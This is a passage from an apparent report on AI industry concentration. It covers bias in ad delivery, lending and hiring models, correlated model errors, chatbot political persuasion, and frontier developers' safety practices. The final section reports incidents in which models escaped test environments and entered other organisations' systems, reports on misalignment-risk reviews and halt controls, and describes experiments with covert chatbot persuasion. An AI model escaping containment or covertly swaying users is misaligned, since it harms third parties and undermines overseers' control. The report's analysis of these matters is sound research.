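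Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that advertisers bid against each other for each viewer's attention, and young women's attention costs more because retailers value it highly. An employer who asks for the most views on a fixed budget therefore reaches more men than women. More competition among retailers would widen the gap. However, the study used a single advertisement, inferred the auction's role from separate price data, and measured views, not job applications.

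For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran different job ads on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that rival bids should have affected them all alike. In the most extreme cases, the people shown the ads were 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber industry jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs at taxi companies. They also used images too faint for people to see but detectable by software. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's own predictions, and not just price, must have caused some of the difference.

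Ali and colleagues had to infer race from where viewers lived and did not observe who applied. Their finding still fits the group-average explanation, because a platform earns more by showing each advertisement to the people it expects to respond. Facebook's owner, Meta, changed how it delivers housing advertisements only after a settlement with the US government.

### Mortgages online and face to face

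Lending software removes the loan officer who might dislike a borrower, but the lender still has an interest in charging each borrower what they will pay. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two motives in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, using American mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that bear the loss if a borrower defaults. The companies' fee for this guarantee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers match on both, a lender has no risk-based reason to charge one more than the other.

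Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest rates on the guaranteed mortgages. This gap and the one on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) cost them over $450 million a year. A 2019 draft reported that online lenders discriminated about 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders. In the published version, the two groups had similar gaps on the guaranteed mortgages, and online lenders had smaller gaps only on some FHA loans.

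The draft suggested that lenders charge more where they have few competitors or where borrowers rarely compare offers. If so, more lenders would mainly help borrowers who shop around. But the interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found that differences in upfront payments offset the racial gaps in rates on FHA loans, so the cost of discrimination may be much smaller than the rate gaps imply.

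### Language models as recruiters

Audits of hiring usually compare matched résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests 14 language models on a similar choice, using 24,024 matched pairs of profiles and about 6,000 real job postings. Some of its results are below, in percentage points.

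| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None clear | 5.80 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favor of Black names | None clear |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None clear | None clear |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored white or male applicants. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training methods reversed the bias, though they did not test this. Only one model was from 2023, so the reversal could also reflect something particular to GPT-3.5-turbo more than a trait of its generation. The models had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, a restriction that real screening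 software need not impose.

Customers are unlikely to have caused the change. An employer comparing ordinary applicants would typically need well over ten thousand of them to detect a one-point gap reliably, so few buyers could tell a biased model from a fair one.

An audit's setup can change its result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models scored women lower when the job posting used "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence. Language stressing cooperation partly reversed the penalty. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Résumés seldom include such a label, so these results don't contradict Gao and colleagues' findings about names.

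Age bias looks more consistent. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. After post-training, all ten preferred younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, and the bias had grown in eight. Post-training also made the models' choices depend more on qualifications, so it could make a model more useful to employers while leaving older applicants worse off.

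There is less evidence on lending. Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave language models real mortgage applications with race and a credit score added. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval, but instructing the models to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals. The experiment used older models and stated each applicant's race. Fuster and colleagues (2022), whom Gao and colleagues cite, found that conventional machine learning predicted credit risk more accurately but widened disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions.

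### One mistake at every employer

Concentration can also cause the same qualified applicants to be rejected by every employer, a harm that an audit of a single model cannot detect. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers whose screening software wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If each employer uses different software and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software, the chance is 20 percent, even though the average number of wrongful rejections per qualified applicant is still two.

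Buying from ten suppliers may not solve the problem. Suppose all ten products wrongly reject the same 10 percent of applicants, and each also wrongly rejects one in nine of the others at random. Each product still has an error rate of 20 percent, but 10 percent of applicants will be rejected wherever they apply.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in real decisions. The data cover 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and models compared their play with that of each employer's current staff. The vendor reused most results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant many times.

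Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with an average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, about 3 percent would have got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got none, compared with the roughly 0.02 percent expected from independent decisions. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent represents about 20 people.

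Some of the excess may be justified, because weak candidates do badly everywhere and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They point out that rejections in Kline and colleagues' field experiment were no more correlated than chance would predict, but those résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, which removes one good reason for employers to agree. In a more informative simulation, pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. Even so, an applicant would have needed about 25 applications, instead of 10 with independent decisions, to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent.

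The same data show that an average can hide discrimination. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 90 percent. But 10.6 percent of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

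### How far models' errors overlap

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

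Having the same developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after controlling for accuracy and, on the second, for design and size. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike. Splitting up a dominant developer would therefore add less variety than the number of firms suggests, and variety could fall further as models become more accurate.

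Kim and colleagues had 20 models rank real résumés for simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. That figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been unrelated, and 75 percent if every firm had used the same model. Bone and colleagues tested ten models from ten companies. After post-training, at least nine of the ten rejected the same applicant 17.3 percent of the time, up from 5.6 percent before. If each model had decided by coin toss, the rate would have been about 1 percent. Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which employers want. Bias explains why the rate was higher for older applicants (20.1 percent) than for younger ones (14.5 percent).

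*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared algorithm does not necessarily leave more people without work. If ten firms have one vacancy each and rank everyone identically, the top candidate can take only one job, so the other firms move down the list. Ten people get jobs, as they would with ten different algorithms, though probably not the same ten. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better under a shared model, because several firms wanted them and they could choose.

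This is a good reply to the claim that a shared model must raise unemployment. The reply is weaker where software applies a fixed passing score, as pymetrics' models did, because an employer may leave a job open or look elsewhere. It also doesn't help the person who ranks last on the shared list every year. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

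### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may settle whether the supplier of screening software is liable for such errors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. Some rejections came within hours, according to a Reuters report that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) relays in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue under disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group more than others. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, as Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

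More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November and also asked the court to break up the existing group with age claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers configure the software and decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

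That comparison would be informative if similar people had applied for similar jobs at both sets of employers, but nobody has shown that they did. The plaintiffs' expert could not analyze age at all because the data from Workday's side do not record it. No court has yet found that the software discriminates, and the judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The outcome could change who has a reason to look for errors. Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software. If a flaw cost each of them $1 in legal claims and took $1,000 to find and fix, no single customer would pay for the repair, but a supplier liable for the claims against all 11,500 would.

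## Evidence on political influence and disenfranchisement

If screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant, she can sue. A voter who thinks a platform is tilting an election has fewer options, because if she quits the platform, the remaining users can still outvote her. Suppose a platform reaches a million voters in a state and changes 1 percent of their votes. If one user quits in protest, the expected number of changed votes falls from 10,000 to 9,999.99.

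Individual customers therefore can't correct this harm even when they notice it. How much the harm matters depends on how much companies can influence voters.

### A message to 61 million people

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a test Facebook ran on all adult American users who logged in on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. Public voting records for 6.3 million users showed that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with pictures than among those who saw no reminder. The reminder without pictures had no effect on turnout.

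Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The second estimate is less certain because the measured effect of each friend was only slightly larger than chance could produce. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Turnout rose by 0.24 percentage points, and the estimated total was 270,000 votes. The direct effect was statistically significant only after they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010.

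A reminder to vote helps both sides if everyone sees it. *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, a 2014 New Republic essay by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, considers what would happen if Facebook showed the reminder only to people likely to support one candidate. In a state where 5 million evenly divided voters use Facebook, the company might show the reminder to half of them, guessing their politics correctly 80 percent of the time. It would then reach 2 million of the favored candidate's supporters, who would cast 7,800 extra votes, and 500,000 of the opponent's, who would cast 1,950. The favored candidate would gain a net 5,850 votes. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

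Zittrain considers the threat of users leaving the main safeguard, but a weak one. News feeds have no normal version to compare against, and the people with most reason to complain would never learn that others had received a reminder. No company is known to have done this. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) notes that no major platform has admitted to secretly filtering what users see to change their behavior since Facebook published an experiment on users' emotions in 2014. But the lack of admissions is weak evidence when nobody outside the company can check.

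### The order of search results

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. Participants read about candidates through a mock search engine. Everyone had access to the same pages, but for some people the pages favoring one candidate ranked highest.

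Epstein and Robertson's 20 percent figure is misleading. Their most realistic test took place in India just before an election with three candidates, and Zweig recalculated its results in *Watching the watchers*. Of 2,150 participants, a net 77, or 3.6 percent, moved to the candidate whom their search rankings favored. Epstein and Robertson divided the 77 by the 728 people who had supported the favored candidate from the start, which gives 10.6 percent. They reached 20 percent by also leaving out people who had moved away from the favored candidate, reasoning that a search engine could learn not to show such people the biased rankings. Zweig puts the effect at 2 to 4 percent of all voters, depending on the candidate. That is still enough to decide a close election, but the Indian test had no group with neutral rankings, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

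*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested remedies for biased search rankings, using pages about the 2015 British election. Without a remedy, biased rankings raised the favored candidate's votes by 39 percent. If half of the participants supported that candidate beforehand, about 20 in every 100 changed their minds. A warning about the bias cut the increase to 22 percent, labels on each result cut it to 14 percent, and alternating results for the two candidates eliminated it. Noticing the bias unaided did not protect participants in one of the 2015 experiments, where the 8.6 percent who spotted it moved further than the rest, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024).

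Campaigns can answer each other's advertisements, but *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) argues that they cannot counteract search rankings in the same way, because a handful of companies control the rankings. A rival search engine would help only if many voters used it. None of these experiments shows that a real search engine favors a candidate. Participants also had little other information, whereas most voters hear from news media, friends and the campaigns as well.

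### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change.

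In another experiment, published in *PNAS* in 2024, researchers paid some of about 35,000 participants to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Leaving had almost no effect on polarization or turnout. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

These results are evidence that ordinary feeds were not transforming their users' politics within weeks. They are weaker evidence about deliberate influence, because nobody was trying to tilt the feeds. A study of 35,000 people could also easily miss an effect as small as 0.39 points. And because the experiments changed the feeds of a few people but not of those around them, they cannot show what would happen if a platform changed for a whole country. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook made emergency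 changes during the feed experiment that temporarily reduced untrustworthy news in its usual ranking. Meta also decided whether the research could happen, which is a problem whenever the only possible evidence of a company's influence is inside the company.

### One open conversation

Unlike a feed or a ranking, a chatbot can respond to a user's arguments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which a chatbot conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements and that persuasiveness varied by developer.

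Chatbots also persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI and human experts argue for policies in text chats with members of the British public. Compared with a chat about another topic, professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13. In a separate test, people who had talked to AI gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave an extra 7 pence.

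AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters came mostly from volume. AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. AI limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. A conversation with unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so few would leave a chatbot because it misled them.

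Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in the week before an election would still have a larger effect than that when people voted, because the effect would have had less time to fade.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Participants in those experiments had conversations designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to what a company might do in secret. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let 3,160 registered voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an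 unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero, though a more precise three-question scale showed a small effect.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Passing mentions are probably also weak persuasion, since people who did encounter the argument shifted their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation.

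Users of the modified chatbot were also slightly more likely than users of the unmodified one to call it biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They did not measurably use it less, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. This is some of the best evidence that competition could restrain political manipulation by chatbots, since ordinary customers who felt this way could switch to another chatbot.

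Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept the arguments restrained, whereas a company could train its model to persuade and might use it that way for years.

### What a dominant provider could do

Suppose a covert campaign persuades 1 in 100 of a chatbot's users to switch from no to yes in a referendum. If 60 percent of voters use that chatbot, the yes vote rises by 0.6 points and the margin changes by 1.2 points. If 10 percent use it, the margin changes by 0.2 points. If six providers of that size leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out. Having more competitors therefore limits this kind of power even if no user notices the manipulation.

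The protection fails when developers want the same outcome. They might all prefer voters to reject a law that would be expensive for each of them, and then six chatbots could have the same effect as one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a less visible form of power, in which developers decide which positions their models will argue for. If every campaign relies on the same few models, developers could give one side an advantage by preventing the models from arguing for the other, even though both sides have equal access.

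A political influence campaign run through a chatbot would be easier to catch if it were obvious. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could find subtler changes by regularly sending chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. Chatbots are easier to check this way than news feeds, though a chatbot that tailors its answers to each user could still give auditors different answers.

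### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also disenfranchise people by accident, by giving them wrong information about voting. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. The raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 incorrectly answered that Californians could vote by text message. Google's Gemini responded that no voting precinct had the code 19121, which is the postal code of a mostly Black neighborhood in Philadelphia.

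The researchers queried the models through the developer interface, so the public apps may have done better. Developers have also replaced all five models since, so those error rates can't be applied to what voters heard before the 2026 midterms. Even a low error rate could matter because so many people use chatbots. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. If a provider had 100 million American conversations a week and gave a wrong date or place in 2 percent of those about elections, it would misinform about 10,000 people a week.

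Few of these people would find out in time to switch. When companies do correct errors, the pressure may come from someone other than a customer. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok falsely told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states. The chief election officials of five states complained publicly, and Grok then began directing people to an official voting site.

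With several providers, a careful voter could get a second opinion, and an error in one provider's model would reach fewer people. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a voter who trusts the first answer won't ask for another.

### Power over government

Companies can also influence officials directly, without changing anyone's vote. In January 2012 Google covered the logo on its home page to protest an anti-piracy bill and linked to an appeal for users to petition Congress. Congress soon shelved the bill, but Google was one of many opponents, so its own effect is unknown. Users could at least see the protest, and ignore it if they disagreed.

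Companies more commonly seek political influence by spending money. Before the 2026 elections, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules on AI and began with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta started its own political groups. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Rivalry between developers thus brought some funding to both sides of the debate, whereas a single dominant company would have had no reason to fund both.

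The number of firms also affects how much an industry lobbies. If a law would cost AI developers 100 in total and a campaign costing 30 would stop it, a monopolist would pay for the campaign. Ten equal firms would lose only 10 each, so none would pay for it alone. They could pool the cost through a trade association, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

The effect of political spending is harder to measure than the amount. A group that backs 20 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning can expect 18 victories even if its spending changes no results. The threat of spending may also influence legislators who are never targeted, and comparing winners and losers would not reveal that influence.

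### Citizens without economic leverage

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what could happen in the longer run if AI does most of the work. This is a forecast that no experiment has tested, and Carvalho presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. People with wealth and power have so far depended on others to produce goods and fight wars, which gave ordinary people leverage because they could refuse to do this work. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built their welfare states partly to stave off revolution. If machines could produce goods and fight wars, elites would have less reason to fund schools or pay a basic income. AI companies could also pressure a government by cutting off services on which its economy had come to depend.

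Carvalho recommends competition policy, which addresses only part of this argument. Rivals would make it harder for one company to threaten a government with withdrawal, but they would not restore workers' leverage, because ten competing companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one company could. Carvalho acknowledges that mutual dependence can be lost even if the leading companies have no protection from competitors.

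Korinek and Vipra also think that concentration could lead to unprecedented political power if AI came to perform all cognitive work, a scenario they call speculative. They contrast it with a 2024 estimate by Acemoglu that generative AI would add only 0.07 percent a year to economic growth over the next decade. If that is right, the concentration of the AI industry will hardly matter. The estimate is less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it, though automating programming is still far from automating an economy.

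Another reply is that the right to vote doesn't depend on economic usefulness. Retired people can't strike, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This comparison is only partly reassuring. Workers who expect to retire also have a reason to support that spending, and pensioners' votes count only while officials and soldiers respect elections.

Oil-dependent countries offer a rough test of what happens when governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Even if Ross is right, oil doesn't inevitably weaken democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Citizens who wanted a similar claim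 on income from AI would be in a stronger position to demand it while employers still needed their work.

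## What frontier AI developers do about safety, alone and together

Firms in other industries were careful where a failure soon cost them money and often lax where only outsiders suffered. The conduct of AI developers is harder to interpret because a single decision can protect the public, the company's reputation and its position against rivals at once. The most informative cases are those where a developer lost something by showing restraint, or abandoned restraint because of what its rivals were doing.

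### Two decisions to hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic withheld it from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The company let selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but found it unclear how much practical advantage it had in discovering them. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

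This restriction mostly protected potential hacking victims who were not Anthropic's customers, so customer revenue alone gave the company little reason to give up two months of general sales. But Anthropic had other private reasons to wait. A large attack using its model could have brought lawsuits and regulation, the first users were valuable customers, and the news coverage advertised the model's capabilities. Anthropic was also seven months ahead of trend, so it lost little by waiting two. The theory that a lead lets a developer be cautious without losing much explains the episode at least as well as altruism does.

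OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, as well as before release. The earlier review matters because a developer can benefit from a powerful model, and lose control of it, long before any customer sees it.

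Self-interest could explain this pause, because a developer can end up in court if its model escapes. The pause also did little to weaken the developer's competitive position. In Gan's race model, if one of three equal developers delayed by 11 days, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall only from 33.3 to 32.7 percent. A year-long pause would be a much stronger sign that a developer puts safety above its place in the race, but no frontier developer has tried one.

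### Promises that depend on rivals

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they intend to have ready before they further develop or release a model with those abilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Several of these frameworks have let the developer weaken its safety measures if competitors lack comparable ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision in a footnote, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would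 then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, but it is much less sound for accidents. Suppose each of five careless developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6 percent. If one of them eliminates its own risk, the total falls to 7.8 percent. That reduction of 1.8 percentage points is nearly as large as the 2 points it would have achieved as the only developer. The clauses can still help as a threat, like the one that sustains a slow pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if a firm can detect when its rival stops cooperating.

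Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause training whenever its models outgrew its ability to make them safe. Its revised policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and committed it to publishing regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company said it would still consider delaying development if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because Anthropic named its rivals as a reason for weakening its promise, this is close to direct evidence of the pressure that race models assume.

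OpenAI's revised 2025 framework removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks before release. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for product use and model behavior. The change may have had nothing to do with competition, but it left manipulation, the harm that customers are worst at noticing, outside OpenAI's most formal safety process.

OpenAI had also pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling future superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products.

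### Testing against a deadline

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its newest models from months to days. Its sources included testers, one of whom recalled having six months to test GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because automation can repeat known tests quickly but is less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

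The dates on companies' own documents show that some models were released before their safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks afterwards. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it means customers have to choose a model without the information. The developer can also sell the model for several weeks before outsiders can object to anything in the report.

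Testing can itself cause harm. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents too. The harm to the organizations whose systems were entered was a negative externality. The developers disclosed the incidents, which a firm interested only in short-term sales might not have done, although the victims could have made them public anyway.

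### What outside assessors found

On October 20, 2026, the evaluation group METR published a detailed review of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued in the report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers had not intended. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR gave much less credit to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

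A conclusion that rests on limited capability gets weaker with every new model. The withheld examples also gave METR a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence did, so someone who read only the published version would have been too reassured. METR published a harsh verdict even though it needs developers' cooperation to do this kind of work. That is encouraging, but one case cannot show how evaluators would behave if several were competing for the same contract.

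Broader indexes compare companies on what they publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superhuman AI, asked eight experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators for its December 2025 index. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The grades depend on the experts' judgment, and companies can earn credit for documents that may not describe what their staff do.

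The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which university researchers published in the same month, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although the researchers had changed which companies they scored and made some questions harder. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The largest frontier developers were in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing from a high one. This is what one would expect if companies' concern for their reputations affects only the conduct that people notice.

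None of these assessments measures harm itself. Bengio and colleagues stress how little anyone knows about long-term effects, such as how years of relying on chatbots for company or decisions will affect people. A developer can't compete on preventing an effect that neither it nor its customers can measure yet.

### Who pays for safety

Developers would need less persuading to invest in safety if buyers rewarded it. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 600 business technology buyers in 2024. When asked why they had switched models, 46 percent named security and safety, slightly more than named price (44 percent) or performance (42 percent). But these buyers were probably thinking of their own companies' data and reputation. The survey doesn't show whether they would pay extra to protect people outside their companies, or how much.

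Staff may be a more important source of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, tries to start what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can judge safety work that customers never see. But it works only for practices that researchers care about, and many also care about working on the most capable model.

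The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's business, objects that rivals' similar frameworks could instead reflect shared pressure from regulators. The timing doesn't settle which explanation is right. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed three months later, well before any law required one. Between those dates, however, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies for an international summit.

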